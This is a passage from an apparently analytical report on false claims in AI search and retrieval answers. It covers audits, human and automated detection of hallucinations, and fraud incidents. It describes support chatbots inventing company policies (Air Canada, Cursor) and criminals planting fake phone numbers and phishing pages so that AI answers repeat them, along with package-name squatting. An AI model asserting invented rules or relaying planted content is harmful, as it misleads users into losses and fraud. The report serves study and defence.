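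1. Every day they took the searches that were trending in the United States and entered them into Google, 55,393 in all. An overview appeared for 7,583 of them, or 13.7 percent. Searches phrased as questions produced one 64.7 percent of the time.
2. They saved each overview and the text of the pages it cited, except for pages on social media and video sites.
3. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into separate factual claims. It replaced pronouns with names, so that each claim made sense alone, and dropped duplicates, opinions and advice.
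4. The same model compared each claim with the full text of all the pages the overview cited and gave it one of five labels.

This produced 98,020 labeled claims from 7,491 overviews.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the study | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
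| Ambiguous | The pages contradict each other | A film came out in 2024 (one page has 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (it only flies past) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS | 7.0% |

Claims with the last three labels make up the 11.0 percent that the study counts as unsupported. An "omitted" claim appears in the overview but not in the cited pages, and it may well be true. For example, the Coachella pages named other ticket sellers, but none of the pages ruled out AXS.

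People checked both the claims the model extracted and the labels it gave them. In 100 overviews, 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model missed another 273 facts, about one in six of those in the overviews. Human graders reviewed the labels on 100 claims, 20 for each label, and agreed with the model on 98. In the other two cases, the model's label was too generous.

The 11.0 percent may include claims that had support on social media pages the researchers didn't collect. If every unsupported claim that could have come from such a page did, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather forecasts also changed between the time Google wrote an overview and the time the researchers saved the cited page, which is why fewer than half of the claims about climate and weather counted as supported. The extraction step discards instructions to the reader, so "call this number"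 or "ask your manager for approval" would not count as a claim, although people act on such sentences. More than half of the overviews concerned sports or entertainment, so the average is weak evidence about answers on company rules.

The overviews also changed over time. When the same search produced an overview on two dates, the wording was identical in only 0.06 percent of cases, and the cited pages usually differed too. Someone who checks an answer today therefore can't assume a colleague will see the same one tomorrow.

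### Good sources and supported claims

Xu and colleagues state that source quality and claim support are largely independent. This is plausible because a model can add details that are not in any of its source pages, however reputable those pages are. Claims that no cited page mentioned were 2.6 times as common as claims that a cited page contradicted.

However, the evidence for independence is weaker than the reasoning for it. The paper does not report how the two measures correlate. The closest comparison it reports is between claim support and how often overviews appear in each subject. The averages by subject suggest some connection, since the five subjects with the highest support, including health and politics, also had above-average source scores. Shopping and technology were low on both.

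A second audit of the same product distinguishes whether a cited page supports a statement from whether the statement is true. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 realistic health questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians wrote grading criteria for every question. Google returned an overview for 96.4 percent of them. The researchers estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7 percent of the statements with citations. Of all statements, 20.8 percent were factual claims with no citation.

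In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained.

A model then graded the overviews against the physicians' criteria, and they earned 54.2 percent of the available points for accuracy. For some questions, the physicians had listed a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2 percent of the overviews for those questions contained it. Accuracy was unrelated to how well the citations supported the statements, so a reader could not have used good citations as a sign that the medical advice was right.

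The 56.7 percent is far below the 94.8 percent support that Xu and colleagues found for health claims. That earlier figure comes from only 74 overviews, prompted by trending searches, whereas the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a particular patient. Xu and colleagues also excluded advice and accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, while Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement against the pages cited for it. Agnoli and colleagues' checking program was also rather strict. Its verdicts differed from human judgments on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those the people had found support. The 56.7 percent already includes a correction for such mistakes. These differences make it impossible to tell whether the overviews got worse between spring and autumn.

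### News and voting

News questions are harder to grade because an answer can be accurate but one-sided. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported on a test in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The headline figure of 90 percent covers the same answers but also counts those that failed on bias or choice of sources, so quoting it as a factual error rate overstates the errors by a factor of two and a half.

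A larger project monitored seven products during the US midterm campaign: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents interim results from 151,872 answers about 63 close races. The researchers used the exact wording of common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions are more typical than those in the legal study.

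In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics stated something wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. A false statement about the history of a polling place does no such harm. The 5.9 percent figure is the better model for security because it counts only errors that could change what someone does.

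Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. The release gives no sample size for October, so it is hard to judge how precise these rates are. Voting questions asked in Spanish led to a refusal, an error message or no answer 32 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

The campaign also included a case in which AI answers drew false claims from real sources. On October 20, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data. By then, major poll aggregators, including The New York Times, had included its numbers. According to *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), a post by Innovating for the Public Good, the organization that Gardner founded, the invented polls had reached AI answers about 15 races.

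### From claims to whole answers

An error rate per claim and an error rate per answer can describe the same product and look completely different. Let p be the share of claims that are unsupported and n the number of claims in an answer. If errors are independent, meaning that one unsupported claim makes another neither more nor less likely, then

P(at least one unsupported claim) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

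With the 11 percent that Xu and colleagues measured and an answer of eight claims, this gives

1 − 0.89⁸ ≈ 1 − 0.39 = 0.61

So about 61 percent of such answers would contain at least one unsupported claim, or 35 percent at the lower estimate of 5.3 percent per claim.

It is doubtful that unsupported claims occur independently, and without that assumption, the share of answers containing at least one could be anywhere from 11 to 88 percent. It would be 11 percent if unsupported claims always occurred together, so that an answer had either eight or none, and 88 percent if no answer had more than one.

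The measured overviews lie between these extremes. They averaged 12.9 claims, for which the formula predicts that 78 percent would have at least one unsupported claim, but only 58.1 percent did. Some of this gap arises because overviews vary in length, so applying the formula to the average length overstates the result. But the errors also cluster. If errors were independent, more than half of the claims in a 12-claim overview would be unsupported only about once in 10,000 cases. Xu and colleagues found that 205 of 7,491 overviews, or one in 37, had support for fewer than half of their claims. Very short overviews can explain only part of this difference.

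Errors should cluster within answers, given how these systems work. If the search returns the wrong year's accounts, every figure in the answer may be wrong, and a model that has written one false sentence tends to continue consistently with it. Some subjects are also harder than others, so answers about them contain more errors. Measurement errors cluster too. If a weather page changes after the answer is written, the whole forecast looks unsupported.

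The relevant rate depends on how someone uses the answer. A lawyer who pastes a full answer into a brief needs the rate per answer. For an access decision, as in the payroll example, an average over all claims may understate the risk because the decisive claim is often harder to get right than the background.

### Why the rates differ

The table puts the audits side by side.

| Audit | Questions | Unit | What counts as a failure | Rate |
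|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Hard legal questions | Answer | False, or cites a source that does not back it | 17–33% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Claim | Cited pages do not back it | 11.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Answer | At least one such claim | 58.1% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Detailed health questions | Cited statement | Its cited pages do not back it | 43.3% |
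| Forum AI, in Bloomberg | Election news | Answer | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Gardner | Voting logistics | Answer | Wrong or outdated fact | 13.9% |
| Gardner | Voting logistics | Answer | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

The AI Overviews have a higher rate per answer than any of the legal tools, even though the questions were mostly easier. This doesn't mean they are less reliable, because the studies used different criteria. An overview could fail for omitting one detail from a list of concert ticket sellers, whereas the legal study assessed an answer's key propositions and classified a true statement without a citation as incomplete.

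The difficulty of the questions matters just as much. Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions because lawyers most need research tools for them and because the vendors' promises covered them. They say their rate does not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use, which only the vendors could measure. By contrast, the laboratory comparison of three RAG products described earlier used short factual questions, nearly all with a matching document, and found only 2 or 3 percent of answers wrong.

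The definition of failure can raise or lower a product's failure rate, since a count of unsupported claims includes some true claims and misses false ones that have a source, such as the Wedgewood polls. A buyer comparing two products therefore needs results for both from the same audit.

### Vendors' replies and the missing human comparison

Vendors have mostly responded to audits by asking for data or offering a different kind of evidence. After the Forum AI test, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company would welcome a chance to review the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The request is reasonable, since an outsider can't check a grade without seeing the graded answer.

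Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (December 3, 2026) reports that the company's safeguards pointed people to reliable sources. It does not directly address the voting test, and both findings could be true, since an answer can link to an official election website and still give the wrong deadline. People do ask Claude such questions. The post reports that on Election Day, more than 5 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, and that most people with election questions wanted information, such as how to register.

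A more basic objection is that people make mistakes too, and auditors seldom measure how many. The legal study compared its tools with GPT-4, not with lawyers working on the same 202 questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with an ordinary search engine. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, argued that AI tools should be compared with existing ways of searching, which were never perfectly useful or neutral.

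Any measured error rate depends partly on who does the grading, because even experts disagree. When Agnoli and colleagues compared judgments on 3,000 HealthBench examples, the grading model agreed with physicians slightly more closely than the physicians agreed with one another.

The objection is strong against anyone who concludes from these audits that AI answers are worse than the alternative, but it does not affect the finding that products sold as free of hallucinations were not. For access decisions, a company could make the comparison itself by giving the same requests to its help desk and its assistant, hiding the source of each answer from the graders, and counting false grants and false denials separately. The separate counts matter because a help desk that refuses too often and an assistant that allows too much could have the same overall error rate, but only the assistant's errors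 would give unauthorized people access to files such as payroll records.

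## Whether readers and automated checkers can spot the false claims

Auditors check AI answers against sources or known facts, but ordinary users seldom have time to do this. Some researchers assume that users cannot notice errors without such checks. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write that "a reader cannot tell a grounded sentence from an invented one". Their experiments tested software rather than readers, though other researchers have tested readers.

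### Judging an answer by its wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge an answer from its text alone. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, but no sources, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

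The study's measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which developers of automated checkers use too:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer got the higher rating) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table compares the readers' ratings with the probabilities that the models computed internally, which the readers did not see.

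| Answers from | Readers | Model's internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.592 | 0.781 |

Given one right and one wrong answer, readers rated the right one higher about 60 percent of the time, only slightly better than guessing. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Steyvers, quoted by UC Irvine (2025), calls this a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

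A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Long explanations raised readers' confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for answers that gave no reasons. Readers responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

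Most participants knew little about the subjects, the researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50 to 63 percent of the time, and the models are old. The study is still a fair test of people who have only the wording to go on, as employees often do when they ask about an unfamiliar rule.

### Whether a bad citation lowers trust

RAG systems usually give readers citations. In spring 2024, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) tested how citations affected 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on topics such as gun control and adult vaccines. One group saw the answers without references, and another saw the same answers with clickable links. All participants rated the answers on a seven-point scale for qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

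The links had small effects, raising average trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12 points. For seven of the questions, Li and Aral made a second version with one faulty link, which was either broken or led to an irrelevant page. Average trust was 0.02 points lower with the faulty link. That difference could easily be chance, and the data rule out a drop of more than roughly 0.05 points.

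(They left out the other two questions because Google's original answers already had faulty references. The answer about fighting inflation recommended tax cuts and more government spending, and cited an article about fighting deflation.)

People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each question. They spent the most time on their first question, but even there a faulty link did not lower their trust.

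The experiment measured trust rather than the ability to spot false claims, since the text was the same whether the links were good or bad. Participants had little reason to check the links, because only one per answer was faulty and their pay was fixed. Still, the result shows that a list of links can make an answer more credible even when nobody verifies it. A company should therefore not assume that employees will notice when an assistant cites the wrong policy.

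Li and Aral also highlighted doubtful statements in orange, which lowered trust. Readers react to visible warnings, so an automated checker could help them if its warnings were accurate.

### How often readers check

In ordinary searches, people rarely open the sources of an AI summary. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports a Pew Research Center analysis of nearly 69,000 Google searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. When an AI Overview appeared, people clicked a source link inside it in 1 percent of searches. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent, compared with 15 percent when there was no overview. That gap may partly reflect different kinds of searches, since overviews appear mostly for questions. The habit also predates AI summaries, as *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) cites earlier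 research in which other summaries and snippets on search pages reduced clicks.

In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, but participants hovered over them only about 22 percent of the time and clicked them about 12 percent of the time. Participants were still highly satisfied with Qwen, even though its references were less accurate.

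People who rarely click a chatbot's links may still check its answers in other ways. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants could question a chatbot, open the links it supplied or look elsewhere, and only 13 percent did none of these. The most common way of checking was to use web pages the chatbot had not supplied. The most common number of chatbot links opened was zero.

A search engine can help people check public facts, but not a company's private payroll rule. The employee would have to open the policy or ask the payroll team. People may also check only when they already doubt the answer. One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) wrote that "if something seems off I ask someone about it or search it up". The employee would probably have no such doubt about the invented payroll rule on the confidentiality agreement.

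### What experts miss

Experts can check an answer against what they already know. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced scientists and engineers at NASA each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers, and a RAG system answered from those papers. The task was especially favorable to the experts because they were judging answers about their own work. They first commented freely on the answers, then went through them with a checklist of error types.

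Without the checklist, all ten experts noticed that the system had misinterpreted something in their papers, and eight noticed wrong details in broadly correct answers. Only one noticed invented citation details, such as false author names or page numbers, and that was partly luck, because the error was in the expert's own name. With the checklist, eight experts found invented citation details according to the study's table, although its text names only five.

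A short checklist therefore seems to help even experts. Some of the gain may come from spending longer on the answers, since nobody reviewed them a second time without the checklist. The study also doesn't measure what share of the errors the experts found. Its system used Mixtral 8x7B, an older and fairly small model, so newer systems may make fewer errors or less obvious ones.

A wrong suggestion can also lead experts to make mistakes they would otherwise avoid. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists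 and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones.

The figures do not transfer directly to RAG because the suggestions were categories, not written answers, and nearly a third of those after the first ten were wrong. But the radiologists had the evidence on screen, which most readers of an AI answer do not. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made diagnoses less accurate than no AI advice. The review adds that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

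Calling the false claims "undetectable" is therefore too strong for readers who know the subject, but nearly accurate for readers who can judge an answer only by its wording. An employee who asks about access to the payroll folder usually doesn't know the rule, and so has only the wording to judge by.

### How automated checkers work

Many automated checkers split an answer into separate claims and test whether the retrieved text entails each one. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. The checker may be a small model trained for this purpose or a large model with a suitable prompt. Mulakkayala and colleagues prompted Qwen 2.5 32B to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the source supports a claim, then turned the probabilities of those two words into a score:

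P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.12 and "No" 0.48, the score is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.48) = 0.2. The system flags every claim that scores below 0.5.

Another method, used by the tool SelfCheckGPT, is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. The answers should agree if the model has read the rule in question, but may differ if it is inventing one. This takes several times as much computation as a single answer, and it misses mistakes that the model repeats. The three commercial RAG products described earlier seldom changed their answers to unanswerable questions, so this method would have exposed few of their errors.

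A checker can also examine the model's internal computation. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from each generated token to score how much each earlier token contributed to it. The method combines these scores into links between larger pieces of text. Supported passages of an answer tend to depend on the retrieved text, while hallucinated ones depend more on what the model has just written. A small second model then labels each passage, and the system rejects the answer if too many look hallucinated.

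The invented payroll rule might show this pattern, because it builds on the sentence before it. But companies that use commercial models normally lack the access this check requires.

A method that needs less computation measures only how closely an answer resembles the retrieved text. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) tested it on 5,767 answers from six models. The software turned sentences and passages into vectors, as a search system does, and calculated what share of an answer's sentences resembled at least one passage. The AUROC was 0.589, about the same as for the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. Adding other measures of the same kind lowered it to 0.556.

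For some models, including GPT-4, the method rated hallucinated answers as closer to the sources than accurate ones. One hallucinated GPT-4 answer, about cleaning under a laptop keyboard, got a perfect score because its phrasing followed the retrieved passages so closely. GPT-4 hallucinated in only 4.4 percent of its answers, so its 146 test answers probably included about six hallucinations, and the reversal may not be reliable. Still, it suggests that when a model writes better, its errors can look more like the source.

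### Detection scores and wrong details

Shen's answers come from RAGTruth, the usual test for hallucination detectors in RAG. It contains 17,790 answers from six models, in which people have marked the unsupported words. Researchers describe a detector's results with three numbers:

- Recall is the share of faulty answers that the detector flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged answers that are in fact faulty.
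- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Mulakkayala and colleagues trained Llama 2 models as detectors and tested them on 2,700 of these answers. They trained each size five times from different random starting points, and one run in five produced no usable output. The other four runs of the larger model, which has 13 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 78.8 percent. The best run flagged 916 answers, of which 740 were faulty, and missed another 203 faulty answers. It therefore caught 78.5 percent of the faulty answers (its recall), and 80.8 percent of the answers it flagged were faulty (its precision).

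A detector that judges whole sentences can overlook a single wrong name, date or number, because the rest of the sentence matches the source. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, check such details separately:

1. The software extracts names, numbers and noun phrases from the answer and finds the most relevant part of the retrieved text for each.
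2. It compares the two by wording, by meaning and by the numbers they contain.
3. It repeats the comparison after small changes, such as deleting the best-matching evidence or removing punctuation. If the match disappears, it was probably a coincidence.
4. It uses the resulting scores to train a single model that marks unsupported details.

The number comparison divides the count of distinct numbers that appear in both texts by the count of distinct numbers that appear in either. Suppose an answer gives the payroll policy's effective date as February 11, 2026, but the policy gives it as February 1, 2026. Only 2026 appears in both, out of three distinct numbers (1, 11 and 2026), so the score is 1/3. Comparing whole sentences would barely register the difference.

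With Llama 2 13B, the method reached an AUROC of 0.879. It is less suited to catching errors in how a sentence connects its details. The invented payroll rule, for example, has no wrong name or number, since the current policy mentions contractors, the agreement and the folder. A company would also need to test the whole claim.

Small errors of both kinds are common in practice. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 warnings from an automated checker. Of these, 284 were real hallucinations and 235 were the checker's mistakes. The rest involved differences between sources or between versions of a guideline. Experts confirmed 59 distinct hallucinations, most of them near misses: 25 gave a wrong numerical threshold, and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation. In a company's rules, the equivalent errors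 would be a wrong spending limit, or "should" in place of "must".

The audit compared four versions of the question-answering system. Items that the checker flagged in all four were real hallucinations 56 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for items it flagged in only one. A company could therefore start by reviewing the items flagged in the most versions.

### Why so many warnings are false

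A checker with good scores can still produce as many false alarms as real catches, because most claims are supported. Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 claims and 110 are unsupported, the 11 percent that Xu and colleagues measured in AI Overviews. If the checker catches 80 percent of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of the supported ones, it flags 88 unsupported claims and 89 supported ones.

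| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 88 | 22 | 110 |
| Supported | 89 | 801 | 890 |
| Total | 177 | 823 | 1,000 |

Only half of the 177 warnings are correct. With b as the share of claims that are unsupported, r as the recall and f as the share of supported claims that the checker wrongly flags, the general formula is

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The value of b varies widely between uses. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, found that small models without retrieval hallucinated on 2.5 percent of its common-sense questions and 93 percent of its deliberately misleading science questions. With the same r and f as above, 17 percent of warnings would be correct at the lower rate and 99 percent at the higher one. A company therefore cannot judge a checker by the vendor's precision figure unless the company's own answers contain errors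 about as often as those in the vendor's test.

The imaginary checker would still be useful to a person who reviews its warnings. By reading only the 177 flagged claims out of 1,000, the reviewer would find 80 percent of the errors, and only 2.7 percent of the unflagged claims would be unsupported. But the checker would work badly if it blocked answers automatically. If false alarms occurred independently, an answer with eight supported claims would have a 57 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of triggering at least one.

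The claim checker that Mulakkayala and colleagues built had a similar problem. They compared its decisions with the human marks on 6,921 claims, 1,206 of which were unsupported. It caught 86 percent of those but also flagged 27 percent of the supported claims, so only 40 percent of its warnings were correct. Flagging only claims that scored below 0.1 raised this to just 46 percent and reduced the catch to 79 percent. Yet its AUROC was 0.881, which looks impressive on its own. (The true precision may be somewhat higher or lower, because the software's claims did not line up exactly with the words that people had marked.)

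### Repairing a flagged answer

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways to repair the 916 answers that their detector had flagged. They split these answers into 7,926 claims, of which the claim checker rejected 3,014. One version deleted every rejected claim, another tried to replace each one with the most similar piece of the source text, and a third used a smaller model to rewrite it. Before accepting a replacement, the software checked it for names, dates and numbers that were not in the source and ran the claim checker again. If no replacement passed, it deleted the claim.

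In one successful repair, the original answer said that a woman could receive a 15-year prison sentence, which the source supported, and that police had arrested her on March 26, a date missing from the source. The repair changed this to "She could face 15 years in prison," which removed the invented date and kept the supported claim. Deleting the whole statement would have removed both.

Another repair lost the original meaning. An answer described a restaurant's ambiance as "classy and casual", with upscale and trendy elements. The software replaced this with a sentence from the source that called the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence passed the checks because the source supported it, even though it was about the menu and not the ambiance.

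Three language models then judged the answers before and after repair. For each repair, the table shows the percentage-point drop in the share of answers that a judge considered hallucinated.

| | Delete | Replace with source text | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B as judge | 39.2 | 31.7 | 28.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B as judge | 26.1 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B as judge | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Share of claims kept | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |

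Rewriting improved the results by 28.4, 20.9 or 1.5 points, depending on the judge. Gemma labeled more than 94 percent of the answers hallucinated under every repair, so its scores could hardly show an improvement. Of the answers in which people had found no hallucination, it labeled only 2.3 percent clean, and the other two judges only 22 to 26 percent. Qwen, whose scores showed the largest improvements, had also checked the claims, so it was partly evaluating its own work. All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, and that ranking is more trustworthy than any individual figure.

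The ranking does not show that deletion is the best repair, because a system can always reduce hallucinations by removing more text, and the study did not measure whether the remaining answers were useful. The system edited 83.5 percent of the 176 flagged answers in which people had found nothing wrong. Some of those edits may have removed errors that people had missed, but with so many false alarms, many probably removed accurate text.

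Wrong deletions are especially dangerous in access rules. If a correct answer says that contractors may open a folder but need written approval, and the checker deletes the approval requirement, the remaining text wrongly implies that they can open the folder without approval. Withholding the whole answer and referring the request to a person would be safer.

### False claims that pass the check

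Even a perfect support checker would accept the rule from the withdrawn payroll policy, because the policy supports it. The other methods would also miss the error, since repeated answers would probably agree, every name would match, and the model's internal computation would show that it had relied on the retrieved text. All of these checks would miss false claims from a planted document for the same reasons.

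Automated detectors find most of the false claims that the retrieved text doesn't support. But a checker that compares the answer only with that text cannot detect a false claim that comes from a genuine source. To catch such a claim, it needs other information, such as the policy's end date, a list of approved sources, or the access rules in a form that software can test (covered in a later section).

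## Incidents in which false answers led to fraud or loss

Most publicly known losses from false AI answers come from customer service, travel and shopping. Companies have little reason to disclose mistakes about access to their own files, so few cases like that of the payroll folder become public. In some known incidents, the model invented the false claim, while in others it repeated text that a criminal had put online for search systems to find.

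### Invented company policies

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people who travel after a death in the family. According to the chatbot's answer, customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's real policy ruled out refunds after the trip, and it refused to pay. Moffatt went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which in February 2024 ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

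Air Canada argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments and held that a customer has no reason to expect one part of a company's website to be less accurate than another.

It is unclear whether the chatbot used retrieval, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may not have been a modern language model.

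In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a code editor with AI features, found that the program logged them out whenever they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support and was told, in a reply signed "Sam", that the logouts were due to a new policy limiting each subscription to one device. No such policy existed. The user posted the reply on Reddit, and others announced that they were canceling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, then apologized and explained that the reply had come from an AI support bot. It is not known how many customers left or whether the bot had searched any company documents.

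Air Canada's support service promised a customer a refund that the rules forbade, while Cursor's told a customer that something was forbidden when the rules allowed it. Both customers acted reasonably, because a company's own support service is normally the right place to ask about its rules.

### Invented web addresses and package names

Nobody set out to profit from those two invented policies. An invented web address is more dangerous because a criminal can register it and receive everyone the model sends there. Netcraft sells protection against phishing, in which criminals use fake websites or messages to collect passwords. Its *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a mid-2025 test in which the company's researchers asked a model in everyday language where to log in to 50 well-known brands. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to SC Media's *Incorrect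 links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say*.

The answers contained 131 hostnames, the part of a web address that identifies the site. Of these, 34 percent did not belong to the brand. Nearly 30 percent of the 131 were unregistered, parked or otherwise inactive, which left them open to takeover, and another 5 percent belonged to unrelated businesses.

Netcraft's figures don't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own, because the figures count addresses, not users. The model gave an average of 2.6 addresses per brand, so someone could receive a right one and a wrong one together. The share of users at risk depends on which brands people ask about and which address they try. The test also measured only the opportunity for fraud, since an inactive address can't be used to collect passwords until somebody builds a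 website there.

GPT-4.1 does not search the web unless a developer connects a search tool, so it probably produced these addresses from what it learned in training. Retrieval should prevent many invented addresses, because most brands' real login pages are easy to find, but it can also return a criminal's page. SC Media reports that when Netcraft asked Perplexity, an AI search service, for the Wells Fargo login page, the first source in the answer was a phishing link.

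Programmers face a similar risk with packages, which are ready-made software components that they download by name from public registries. For *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and checked whether the recommended packages existed. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

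An attacker can use an invented package name only if it comes up again for other people. Spracklen and colleagues therefore took prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. In 43 percent of cases the same name appeared in all ten runs, so an attacker would not need to guess which names to register. In 39 percent of cases the name never reappeared. The main test did not use retrieval. When the researchers added information about real packages to the input of two open models, the rate of invented names fell, but not to zero.

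The security researcher Bar Lanyado showed that people do install packages with such names. Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a package called "huggingface-cli", although no package had that name, and registered an empty one under it. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and the Chinese company Alibaba included it in the installation instructions for a research project. Nobody lost anything, since the package was empty. The number of people behind those downloads is uncertain because automated programs also download packages.

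### Planted support numbers

The clearest reports of stolen money involve fake customer service numbers. Criminals plant pages that list their own phone number as a well-known company's, and AI answers repeat it. *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, describes the general method as content made to look trustworthy to both AI systems and people.

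Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* describes an early victim named Rivlin, who needed to arrange a pickup. The person who answered the phone knew the exact pickup location and quoted accurate prices, so Rivlin gave his credit card details. The next morning there were fraudulent charges on the card. The blog connects the case with research by Aurascape, an AI security company, which found that answers from both Google and Perplexity contained false phone numbers drawn from hacked websites, YouTube videos and Yelp reviews.

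By September 2026, researchers were describing this as an industry. In work known as Dark Sourcery, the Israeli researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz built a system that detects such campaigns. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the system has found active attacks on 374 brands, including the airlines Delta, Lufthansa and Emirates, the travel platforms Airbnb and TripAdvisor, and the banks Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo. Thousands of new posts appear every day, many on government and university websites. Removing a post often doesn't help, because search systems can still find archived copies.

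People find these numbers by asking ordinary questions, such as how to cancel a flight or when a bank branch opens. The people who answer sound professional and offer to do what the caller wants, but charge far more than the official price. Some victims may never realize that they called the wrong company, because they get their flight changed and assume that the airline is expensive.

The figure of 374 counts brands under attack, not brands for which an AI system gave a false number, and it does not measure victims or losses.

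### What happened to one group of travelers

Michelle Couch-Friedman handles complaints from travelers for The Points Guy, a travel website, and regularly hears from people who lost thousands of dollars after calling a false number that Google displayed. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *The surprising new way scammers are fooling Google*, reports that Google's AI Overview and AI Mode have presented such numbers as the official support lines of many major travel companies. Scammers plant pages containing the numbers on the hacked websites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies, whose administrators don't notice the pages.

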